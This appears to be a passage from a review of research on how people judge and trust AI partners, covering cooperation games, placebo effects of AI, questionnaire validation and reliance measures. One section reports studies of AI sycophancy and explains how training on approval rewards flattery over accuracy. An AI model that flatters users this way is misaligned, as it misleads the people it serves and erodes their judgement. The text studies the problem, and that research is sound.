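Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on two dimensions. Warmth is how well the stranger's goals seem to fit with one's own, and competence is how effectively the stranger pursues those goals. These dimensions roughly correspond to benevolence and ability in the model by Mayer and colleagues. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested how each affects people's choice of an AI partner in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*.

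The researchers used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a small room picking up coins that each match one player's colour. Under the basic rules, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking any coin within reach therefore always benefits a player in the short run, but the pair scores highest if both leave each other's coins alone.

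The team trained agents to maximise a mixture of both players' points:

$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{other}}\sin\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ sets how much the other player's points count. At 0° they don't count at all, and at 45° they count as much as the agent's own.

| Coin the agent takes | Effect on the other player | Value to selfish agent (0°) | Value to prosocial agent (45°) |
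|---|---|---|---|
| Its own colour | 0 | +1 | +0.71 |
| The other player's colour | −2 | +1 | −0.71 |

The selfish agents learned to take every coin, while the prosocial ones learned to avoid the other player's coins. McKee and colleagues also varied how many errors the agents made. Half of the agents carried out every move they chose. For the rest, a program replaced the chosen move with a random move 50% of the time. This gave four agents, one for each combination of selfish or prosocial and steady or error-prone.

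The main evidence on partner choice comes from the third of their three studies. Each of 301 people played a one-minute round with one of the four agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. They then chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone. Points were worth money, and the rules had changed slightly so that nobody could lose any. People clearly noticed how the agents differed in warmth and competence. Prosocial agents scored 2.14 for warmth on what appears to be a 0-to-4 scale, and selfish ones 0.79. Steady agents scored 2.75 for competence, and error-prone ones 1.95.

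Only perceived warmth and the person's own score predicted whether they would play with the agent again. A rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 2.27 for warmth and by 1.47 for score. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing the agent, that would raise the chance to 69% for warmth and 60% for score. Perceived competence had no significant effect in the appendix's detailed results (p = 0.44), although the paper's main text describes it as significant.

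In the first two studies, about 100 people each played with all four agents and compared them in pairs. Perceived warmth again had the strongest effect, but people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and left the explanation to later research. A likely reason is that a skilful selfish partner takes more of your coins than a clumsy one. People did prefer the error-prone selfish agent to the steady one, and they rated error-prone agents as slightly warmer on average.

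So people may keep choosing a partner that makes many mistakes, even when they notice the mistakes. However, players never saw a running total of their points, which may have made the score matter less to them. The game also gave people a good reason to care about warmth, because a selfish partner lowered their score.

### Equal scores, unequal ratings

In the card game Hanabi, players share a single score, so conflicting interests can't explain why they prefer one partner to another. Two players try to build five coloured piles in order, for up to 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed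 rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

Team scores didn't differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better Hanabi player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Two others gave the same rating after scoring 68 against 48 and 57 against 28.

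People found Other-Play's strategy hard to follow. Some agents of this type use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard a particular card, a convention a human partner has no way of knowing. Other-Play also failed to act on people's hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant complained. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, probably because playing with it made experienced players' knowledge of the game less useful. Novices rated the two partners about equally.

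With only 29 people and widely varying scores, the study can't show that the two agents were equally good partners. But it is hard to dismiss that these players preferred SmartBot after doing much better with Other-Play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) supports the general finding with 241 people and a wider range of Hanabi agents, including SmartBot, several learned agents and one that made random moves. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than features of the agent's play, such as the diversity of its actions and how well it worked with other AI agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also used Hanabi, to test new questionnaires on cooperation.

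### Credit for the user's own good choices

In the drone studies, trust followed outcomes that depended partly on luck, but ratings can also vary with outcomes that depend on people's own decisions. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear killed the player's character, but putting it on took time.

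The robot's correct and incorrect readings followed a fixed script, so differences in results among people who had the same version of the robot came from their own choices. Afterwards, people rated statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" from 1 to 7. Those who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers adjusted for the version of the robot and how often people had followed its advice. In the model, someone who chose correctly 90% of the time would rate the robot's benevolence higher than someone who chose correctly 70% of the time, by 0.6 points in the first experiment and 0.9 points in the second.

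The results for the robot's other qualities were mixed. People who made better choices rated its integrity higher only in the first experiment. The second experiment provided weak evidence of a link between choices and ability ratings, and too few people completed the ability questions in the first to test this well. This pattern is odd if people were judging the robot's behaviour, since a good result seems more relevant to its ability than to its kindness. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who did well felt good and let that feeling affect their ratings.

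The second experiment complicates this explanation. Among people with the same success rate, those who followed the robot more often rated it as *less* benevolent, with a 5.2-point difference between never and always following it. Someone who got ten percentage points more right only by following its advice ten points more often would have rated it about the same. The higher ratings came from people who were better at telling good advice from bad. Perhaps they paid more attention to the robot and so appreciated it more. People weren't randomly assigned good or bad results, so the data can't separate this effect of attention from the effect of mood.

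Ratings of a learning assistant may be biased in the same way. A student whose essay gets a high grade may decide that the assistant understood what they wanted, even if they rejected most of its suggestions. Another student who used the same assistant but got a lower grade may blame it. Researchers could check for this by collecting some ratings before people know their results.

### When the AI does nothing

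Some ratings depend on what people believe about a system before they use it. In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested for a similar effect in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, using word puzzles that did not adapt to any of the participants. They told some participants that a system would adapt the difficulty to their mistakes, and others that an AI would use a webcam to adapt it to their heart rate and facial expressions. A third group expected no adaptation.

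The first experiment compared the three groups, with 255 people in total. Those who believed the puzzles adapted to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without adaptation, and afterwards thought they had. The webcam story had neither effect. But both groups who expected adaptation agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well, at 4.30 and 4.00 out of 7 compared with 3.54. Some people therefore reported an ability the system didn't have. The groups solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 68% and 71%.

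In the second experiment, 75 people each did one set of puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and one without it. This time the webcam story raised their expectations and their later ratings of how they had done. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, then tested whether a bad description would remove the effect. Their 64 participants had to recognise letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels in only one half of the session. About half had read that the AI improved performance, and the rest that it made performance worse, increased stress and was unreliable.

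| | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Kosch and colleagues, second experiment** | | |
| Expected number correct, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Actual number correct | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| **Kloft and colleagues** | | |
| Estimated number correct, out of 200 | 142 | 130 |
| Actual number correct | 180 | 179 |

In the letter task, people's combined estimates from before and after the task favoured the AI whichever description they had read. Kloft and colleagues then gave only the negative description to 90 people online and required half of them to show they had understood it. Even this half expected to perform better and faster with the AI, though they no longer expected more correct answers.

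People also performed slightly better on the letter task with the supposed AI, responding 7 milliseconds faster and with accuracy 0.7 percentage points higher. Kloft and colleagues attribute this to people taking in information faster when they thought the AI was on. Only 27 of the 64 people fully believed the story, which weakens the evidence for a placebo effect, although the difference in speed didn't depend on whether they fully believed it.

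The participants also rated the AI's usability on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which the average score is about 68 out of 100. Although the AI did nothing, it scored 65 among people given the negative description and 68 among people given the positive one.

This matters for studies of learning agents because researchers often tell people that an agent is learning or adapting to them. If people then rate it above an ordinary agent, some of the difference may come from the description. Researchers can measure this by adding a third agent that they describe as learning but that doesn't learn. If the ordinary agent scores 4.0, the pretend learner 4.6 and the real one 5.0, the learning itself accounts for 0.4 points of the 1-point difference. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the problem more simply, by telling participants nothing about the building helpers.

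Neither placebo study tested whether people would trust the system with something important. The closest evidence is an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, described by Kosch and colleagues, in which people were given control settings for a social media feed. The settings had no effect on the feed, but they raised both people's feeling of control and their trust. This is a concern for the summaries and controls that help people correct an agent, because a control might raise trust even if it has no effect on what the agent does.

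### How approval rewards flattery

Developers can also train an assistant on ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new answers during training. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training also teaches the assistant to agree.

The noisily rational model shows how this can outweigh accuracy. For a choice between two answers, the formula from the drill example (with $\beta = 1$) becomes

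$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that between two equally accurate answers, people choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. Flattery is then worth $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Suppose also that accuracy is hard to check, so that between two equally flattering answers they choose the more accurate one only 55% of the time. Accuracy is then worth about 0.20. If these values simply add up, a flattering but less accurate answer beats an accurate but unflattering one by 0.21 points, and people choose it about 55% of the time. An assistant that always gave the answer with the higher score would choose flattery every time, although people had only a slight preference for it.

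Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 language models and how it affected people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all of these posters were. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Newer models may behave differently, but the team's two experiments on people's reactions don't depend on how common sycophancy is.

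In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took this person's side or agreed with the human verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers set up the AI to be either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
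|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Its average quality ratings were 9% higher than the other AI's. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so they probably aren't limited to a few vulnerable people. A friendly tone can't fully explain them either, because they appeared in the first experiment whether the AI wrote in a human-like or machine-like style.

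In these experiments, participants put more trust in an AI whose advice was arguably worse. The case for calling it worse is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where it could be judged against the human verdict. For the real conflicts, the AI heard only one side, and some participants may well have been in the right. The participants also rated the AI straight after using it. Someone who later lost a friend by refusing to apologise might trust it less, but a company that trains on immediate ratings would miss this change.

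An assistant that learns one user's preferences could develop the same problem without further training by its developer. If it treats every "thanks, great answer" as evidence of what the user wants, it may store a rule such as "don't question the user's plans". The user may even confirm the rule when asked. They can really prefer agreement, yet that preference can conflict with what they asked for help with, such as finding out whether a business plan will work. In an assistance game, approval earns no reward, but the assistant still has to infer the user's goal from evidence, and most of that evidence is often approval.

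### When warmth and predictability deserve credit

People can have good reasons, not just biases, for preferring a warm or predictable partner. Siu and colleagues don't blame the Hanabi players for preferring SmartBot. They argue that AI needs to behave in ways people can understand and anticipate to be a useful teammate. A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner interprets it as intended. Experienced people in many jobs make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose actions make no sense to them. Pleasantness also matters in its own right, because satisfaction is part of the ISO definition of usability.

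A predictable agent can be safer to rely on than a more accurate but less predictable one. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of its bookings wrong, always by choosing the wrong date, while another gets 5% wrong in ways that nobody can anticipate. A user who carefully checks only the date will catch all of the first assistant's mistakes and few of the second's. This works when the user knows the pattern and has time to check. If the assistants book overnight and the user can't cancel, the second is the better choice, provided their mistakes are equally serious.

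In Coins, perceived warmth was informative because the warm agents treated the other player better. In the third study, a partner that took a coin of its own colour also earned the player 2 points, whereas one that took the player's coin earned them nothing. The player could see which coins the partner took, and the prosocial agent had to pass up points to leave the player's coins alone. Its behaviour was therefore good evidence of what Lee and See call purpose, but much weaker evidence of whether it would carry out its moves without errors.

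A friendly message is weaker evidence of whose interests an assistant serves, because a developer can easily train almost any assistant to be friendly, whatever it does with the user's data or money. The sycophantic AI in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave up nothing by taking the user's side. An assistant that recommends a cheaper product when its maker earns more from an expensive one provides better evidence. Its user would still need to find out whether it can book the right flight.

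## How trust questionnaires are built and validated

People may rate an agent highly because it seems friendly, because they did well, or because a researcher told them that it adapts. No questionnaire can remove these influences, but researchers can test whether its score reflects trust, a property called construct validity. They often assume it without testing. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires and that more than half change the wording of an established one. Few researchers check whether the altered version is still valid.

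### Writing the items

In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) built a questionnaire to separate cognitive trust, which depends on judgements of an agent's skill and reliability, from affective trust, which depends on feelings about the agent and whether it seems to care. They collected 56 adjectives from five earlier models of trust, removed near-synonyms and matched each remaining word with an opposite, which produced 33 pairs such as "malicious" and "benevolent". People mark one of five points between the two words. This format, called a semantic differential, reduces the effect of people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

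The team then had 151 people read two short scenarios each and rate the agent in them. The scenarios differed in how much trust the agent deserved, whether this came from skill or care, how much was at stake, and whether the agent was a human or an AI. This variety is needed to test whether ratings on the items reflect differences between agents.

### Finding out how many things the items measure

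Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items that people answer in similar ways. The basic model is

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, $F$ is the hidden quality or factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading (how strongly the answer depends on the factor), and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. If all scores are on a standard scale, two items with loadings of 0.8 on the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they belong to different factors that correlate at 0.5, they should correlate at only 0.32. An exploratory analysis starts from the observed correlations and looks for groups. A confirmatory analysis starts from a proposed grouping and measures how well it reproduces the correlations.

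Shang and colleagues found two factors, which matched cognitive and affective trust. They dropped six pairs that were related too strongly to both factors or too weakly to either, which left 18 cognitive pairs and nine affective ones. The rule makes statistical sense, but it removed "malicious–benevolent", "harmful–well-intentioned" and "insincere–sincere", which are among the most direct descriptions of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. The questionnaire therefore separates the two factors more cleanly but covers benevolence and integrity somewhat less fully. The two factors correlated at 0.78, so people who thought an agent was competent usually felt warmly about it too.

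### What Cronbach's alpha can't show

Internal consistency is the degree to which items that should measure the same thing produce similar answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable and 0.8 as good. But alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their correlation:

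| Average correlation | 2 items | 3 items | 6 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Twelve items that correlate with each other at only 0.3 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, so a high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures one thing. For example, six items might measure an agent's skill and six its kindness. If items within each set correlate at 0.6 and the two sets are uncorrelated, the average correlation over all 66 pairs of items is 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.82. A researcher who looked only at alpha would combine two unrelated qualities into a single trust score. Many researchers now also report McDonald's omega, which allows some items to reflect the underlying factor more strongly than others, but neither statistic replaces factor analysis.

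### Comparing the score with something else

Consistent items can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also test whether the score reflects trust. Convergent validity means the score correlates strongly with other measures of trust. Discriminant validity means it correlates less strongly with measures of different things, such as mood or how attractive a screen looks. Researchers can also compare scores between groups known to differ, for instance by showing some people a system that works and others one that fails.

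Any comparison between groups assumes that the items work the same way in each group, which statisticians call measurement invariance. They test in steps whether the items form the same factors, whether the loadings match, and whether people with equal trust give the same average answer to each item. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, found no difference in trust in a hospital avatar between viewers in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Dutch viewers watched in Dutch and the rest in English. If the Dutch wording of one of the three trust items had lowered answers by a point at the same level of trust, the Dutch average would have been a third of a point too low, which could hide a real difference between countries or create a false one.

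Invariance over time matters especially for learning agents. In the first week, a user may call an assistant "reliable" because it doesn't crash. Three months later, the same user may expect it to remember that they hate morning flights, so an unchanged rating could hide a big improvement. Answers to some items can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. One of the seven positive statements in the most common trust questionnaire is "I am familiar with the system". If familiarity alone moves that answer from 2 to 5, the average of the seven rises by 0.43 points. None of the validation studies described here followed the same users over months, so they can't show how much of a rising trust score comes from such effects.

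### Retesting the most common scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) developed that questionnaire for automation. It has 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Five express distrust (for example, that the system is deceptive) and seven express trust (for example, that it is dependable). The developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all 12.

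Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people in the United States, changing only the word "system" to "AI". Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

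The confirmatory analysis used all 2,970 sets of answers to compare a single factor with separate factors for trust and distrust.

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or less |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or more |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model met two of them but clearly missed the first, so it fits better but still not well. Some items probably overlap in ways that neither model allows for, as "dependable" and "reliable" surely do. Two earlier studies, one on automation and one on an AI that appraised property, also supported two factors.

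Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Both scores clearly separated good AI from bad:

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Perceived risk (0 to 100) | 8 | 46 | 39 | 89 |

The AI's behaviour accounted for 45% of the variation in trust and 41% of the variation in distrust. A trust scale must pass this test, but the test is easy, since almost any measure of approval would separate a chatbot that correctly states the colour of the sky from one that doesn't. The result doesn't show that the scale can separate an assistant that understands its user well from one that understands them moderately well. Participants also watched the AI for only a few minutes and never depended on it.

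The trust score correlated at 0.85 with a separate questionnaire on trust in the particular situation. This is good evidence of convergence, but a correlation that high also suggests that the second questionnaire barely captures the intended distinction between general and situational trust.

### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust as two scores and never combining them. Very different users can have the same combined score. Someone who has never used an assistant might rate every statement 1, which gives a score of 1 for both trust and distrust. Another user might score 5 for trust because the assistant books travel very well, and 6.6 for distrust because it once forwarded a private message. When the distrust answers are reversed, both users average 3.5 across all the statements. Yet the first user needs experience with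 the assistant, while the second needs a reason to believe it won't leak a message again.

There is also a theoretical case for treating trust and distrust as separate. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that they are different ways of coping with uncertainty. Trust lets people put bad outcomes out of mind and take a risk, whereas distrust makes them dwell on those outcomes and protect themselves. If he is right, trust and distrust should be associated with different emotions, and to some extent they were. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 with positive feelings and 0.46 with negative ones.

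The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is far from the −1 of perfect opposites. The correlation is probably weaker among people judging the same kind of AI, because the bad videos lowered trust and raised distrust for almost everyone. Removing the effect of the videos, using the published averages and spreads, leaves a correlation of about −0.5. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, but theirs came from ratings of how strongly individual words suggested trust or distrust. Those ratings show that the words have opposite meanings, but leave open whether a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

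The main objection to treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes is that the wording may cause the split. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others misread negative ones. Either tendency can make the answers split into two groups even if people have only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that questionnaires on usability and website design have split in the same way, without good reason to think they measured two things. They argue that theory justifies the split for trust.

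The correlations with feelings don't settle whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because the list of feelings also contains positive and negative words. If distrust were the exact opposite of trust, their true correlations with positive feelings might be −0.29 for distrust and 0.29 for trust. A general habit of agreeing that raised both by 0.12 would produce the observed −0.17 and 0.41. The correlations with negative feelings would need a shift of only 0.07. A better test would add a negative statement of trust, such as "I am not confident in the AI". The case for two attitudes gets stronger if people's answers to it follow their answers to the trust items, but wording is the more likely explanation if they follow the distrust items.

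People can also report both high trust and high distrust because a system does several things. Someone who trusts a chatbot's poems and distrusts its references may have a single, clear attitude to each. Asking about each function separately would show this without assuming that trust and distrust are separate constructs. Reporting two scores is sensible whether or not they are separate, because the same 12 items provide both scores and readers who believe in one dimension can combine them.

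### Choosing an instrument for a learning agent

There are several alternatives to the Jian scale. Bonnie Muir developed hers in the 1980s and 1990s for people supervising simulated industrial plants. In the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction (TPS-HRI), people estimate how often a robot behaves in certain ways. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) uses adjectives to cover both performance and morality. The S-TIAS is a short form of the Jian scale for studies that need frequent ratings.

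| Instrument | What people rate | Length | How researchers tested it | Fit to learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian | Confidence in a system and suspicion of it | 12 items | Factor analysis; good and bad AI | Covers suspicion of intent, but familiarity raises the score |
| Muir | Qualities such as predictability and dependability | A handful, varying by study | Ratings followed faults in a simulated plant | Quick to repeat, but written for machines with a known task |
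| TPS-HRI | Percentage of time a robot is, for example, reliable | 40 items, or 14 in the short form | Expert review; ratings before and after seeing a robot | Mixes early and recent performance |
| MDMT | Adjectives for competence, reliability, ethics, openness and benevolence | 20 items in the later version | Analysis of words people link to trust | Separates skill from good intentions |
| S-TIAS | Three positive statements from Jian | 3 items | Comparison with the full scale; better and worse AI | Easy to repeat, but leaves out distrust |
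| Shang and colleagues | Word pairs for cognitive and affective trust | 27 pairs | Factor analysis with 151 people | Separates skill from warmth, but lost several pairs on intentions |

Most of these items concern the agent's qualities, which Mayer and colleagues treat as causes of trust. A user can find an assistant competent and honest and still be unwilling to let it send an email they haven't read. A researcher who wants to measure willingness to depend on an agent should therefore ask about that willingness too.

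Percentage ratings suit a machine whose ability stays constant better than one that learns. If a robot gets 40% of requests right in the first half of a session and 90% in the second, an accurate participant would rate its reliability at 65%, which describes neither half. The TPS-HRI also includes an item on how often the robot performs "exactly as instructed", which makes little sense for an agent meant to help without full instructions. The MDMT deals with unsuitable items by letting people answer that a word does not fit the robot.

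Researchers can reword or drop such items, but then they have a partly new questionnaire. Heron and Lau (*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2026) cut the TPS-HRI to 12 items and a questionnaire for industrial robots to nine for a pilot study in which people solved puzzles with a talking robot. The shortened versions had alphas of 0.89 and 0.95, but 29 participants were far too few to confirm that the items still formed the intended factors.

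The study also shows that scores can be hard to interpret even when alpha is high. One version of the robot responded to signs of frustration and offered help, while the other mostly answered direct questions. Among the 24 people who could hold a workable conversation with it, the responsive robot scored 77 out of 100 on the shortened TPS-HRI and the neutral one 59. In the other five sessions, the robot failed to understand the person's speech in more than 60% of exchanges. When the researchers included those sessions, the responsive robot's estimated advantage fell from about 13 points to 7, and they could no longer rule out zero. Heron and Lau didn't treat ratings from the failed conversations as valid measures of trust because there had been no real collaboration to judge, though people in those sessions could still answer the questionnaire consistently.

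### What two questions cost

Many experiments measure trust with one or two questions written for that study, as the 2016 study of the predictive robot did. If two items correlate at 0.5, alpha is 0.67, compared with 0.92 for 12 such items. The extra noise in the two-item score makes differences between agents harder to detect. Because the number of participants needed is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$, a study using two items would need about 38% more participants than one using all 12.

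A questionnaire with two items gives only one correlation, so researchers can't tell from it whether the items measure one thing or two. A third item doesn't solve this, because a one-factor model with three loadings can usually reproduce the three correlations exactly. Researchers need at least four items to test a one-factor model on its own. Scores are also hard to compare between studies that used different questions.

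Measuring trust with one item instead of three can change the result. After watching the same video of the hospital avatar, 165 viewers gave it an average trust rating of 3.92 out of 6 on three items and 3.65 on a single item. Their scores were more spread out on the single item (1.42, compared with 1.10). If each of the three items had the same spread as the single item, they correlated at only about 0.4, which gives an alpha of 0.67.

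Short measures are useful when people must report their trust many times. Each person in Guo and Yang's data did so 100 times, which would have required 1,200 answers on the Jian scale. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a single question during the task and use a full questionnaire at the beginning and end. Researchers could then check whether answers to the single question change with the questionnaire score.

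### Cooperation scales and the weak Self items

Two newer questionnaires measure cooperation rather than trust. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, with 14 items on how well a partner cooperates, and the Teaming Perception Scale, with nine items on the experience of being a team. The Teaming Perception Scale has subscales for the team, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. The researchers tested the cooperativity items with 409 people in three studies, and the teaming items in two of those studies.

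In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with a human, a program that followed rules derived from human play, and a second program that had learned the game by practising with the first. The second program did not adapt to the students.

| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
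| Self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Partner type accounted for about 40% of the variation in perceived cooperativity and 36% in overall teaming. Students learned whether they had played with a human or a program before rating their partner, so the human's small advantage over the rule-based program may come from the label. That can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs. But students may have marked the learned program down for lost games as well as for poor cooperation, since programs that train with a single partner often play badly with others.

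The scales are less good at separating cooperation from related concepts. Perceived cooperativity correlated with the partner's perceived competence (0.74), as the researchers expected, but its correlations with warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53) were higher than they expected. Its correlation with the Team subscale was between 0.63 and 0.83. People answered all these questions in the same session, which may have raised the correlations.

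The Self subscale's alpha averaged only 0.55, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.50 in the Hanabi study. This is partly because the subscale has only three items. Three items that correlate at 0.3 give an alpha of 0.56, while twelve would give 0.84. A more serious problem is that the items did not suit the game. One was "I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent", but Hanabi players have no separate goals to put aside. On the other two, students rated themselves highly whoever their partner was. Alpha was higher with chatbots, from 0.57 to 0.78, probably because people could choose how much effort to put in.

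### Trust that the agent has understood

None of the trust questionnaires compared above has a separate score for trust that the agent has understood what its user wants. "The system is reliable" could mean that it carries out tasks without errors or that it chooses the right tasks, and a learning agent can do one without the other. The closest item, from the cooperativity scale, is that the agent "knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me". The human partner scored 4.2 on it, the rule-based program 3.8 and the learned program 2.5. These results are encouraging, but all Hanabi players want the same thing, so the item has not yet been tested on a partner that must discover a private preference.

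The same scale originally had an item on whether the partner could tell that the two players had different approaches to the goal, which is close to what preference learning requires. The researchers dropped the item because it fitted poorly with the others and people felt unsure how to answer it. That was reasonable for a general cooperation scale. Hanabi allows so few hints that players can hardly know what their partner has noticed about their style. People would have more evidence for their answer if they were rating an assistant that shows a summary of what it has learned.

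A separate set of items on understanding could ask whether the agent knows what the user wants, notices when this changes, applies a preference only in the situations it fits, and recognises when it should ask. Researchers could test the items with four versions of a travel assistant. Two would know the user's preferences and two would have them wrong. In each pair, one would make bookings without errors and the other would sometimes fail. Ratings of understanding should depend mainly on whether the assistant has the preferences right, and ratings of competence on whether it makes the bookings without errors. If both sets of ratings rose and fell together, people would probably be giving their overall opinion of the assistant in both. The researchers could then change a user's preferences halfway through and see whether the understanding score falls for an assistant that fails to notice.

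## Measuring reliance and usability in collaboration studies

A questionnaire can record what people think of an agent but not how they use it, so many collaboration studies also measure behaviour and how much effort the agent saves or adds.

### What people do with the agent

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the agent's advice | Whether the person would have decided the same way alone |
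| Switching | Initial disagreements after which the person takes the agent's answer | Whether the agent's answer was better |
| Delegation | Times the person lets the agent act without seeing its output | Whether they trust it or are just short of time |
| Intervention | Times the person stops, corrects or overrides the agent | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Trust slider | Ratings repeated during the task | What the person would actually let the agent do |

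*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, often together. Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

Gor and colleagues measured delegation in a live trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. On some questions, a team's AI partner could answer before the team had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team could mute the AI for the rest of the game. For each decision, the researchers estimated how the team would have scored if it had chosen differently. Eight of the nine teams did better than if they had never muted an AI, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best possible moment, and 73% came too late. Counting mutings alone would not have shown how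 late they came. However, the benchmark is harsh because it assumes perfect foresight, and a team often has to watch an AI fail before it knows that the AI is unreliable.

When people rarely intervene in an agent's work, the agent may have made few mistakes, or people may not have been checking. In an experiment from the 1990s, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting a few errors and logging whether people opened the agent's work.

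Trust sliders can track changes in trust that a final questionnaire would miss, and an agent could respond to those changes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests an assistant that shows supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. But frequent questions interrupt the task and remind people to think about trust. The input device can also affect the ratings. Heron and Lau suspect that one of their two trust scales was less precise because people had to move a slider with a touchpad.

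### Right to switch, right to hold firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take the quality of the advice into account. The person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers then calculate

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user switched to the right answer}}{\text{times the user was first wrong and the agent right}}$$

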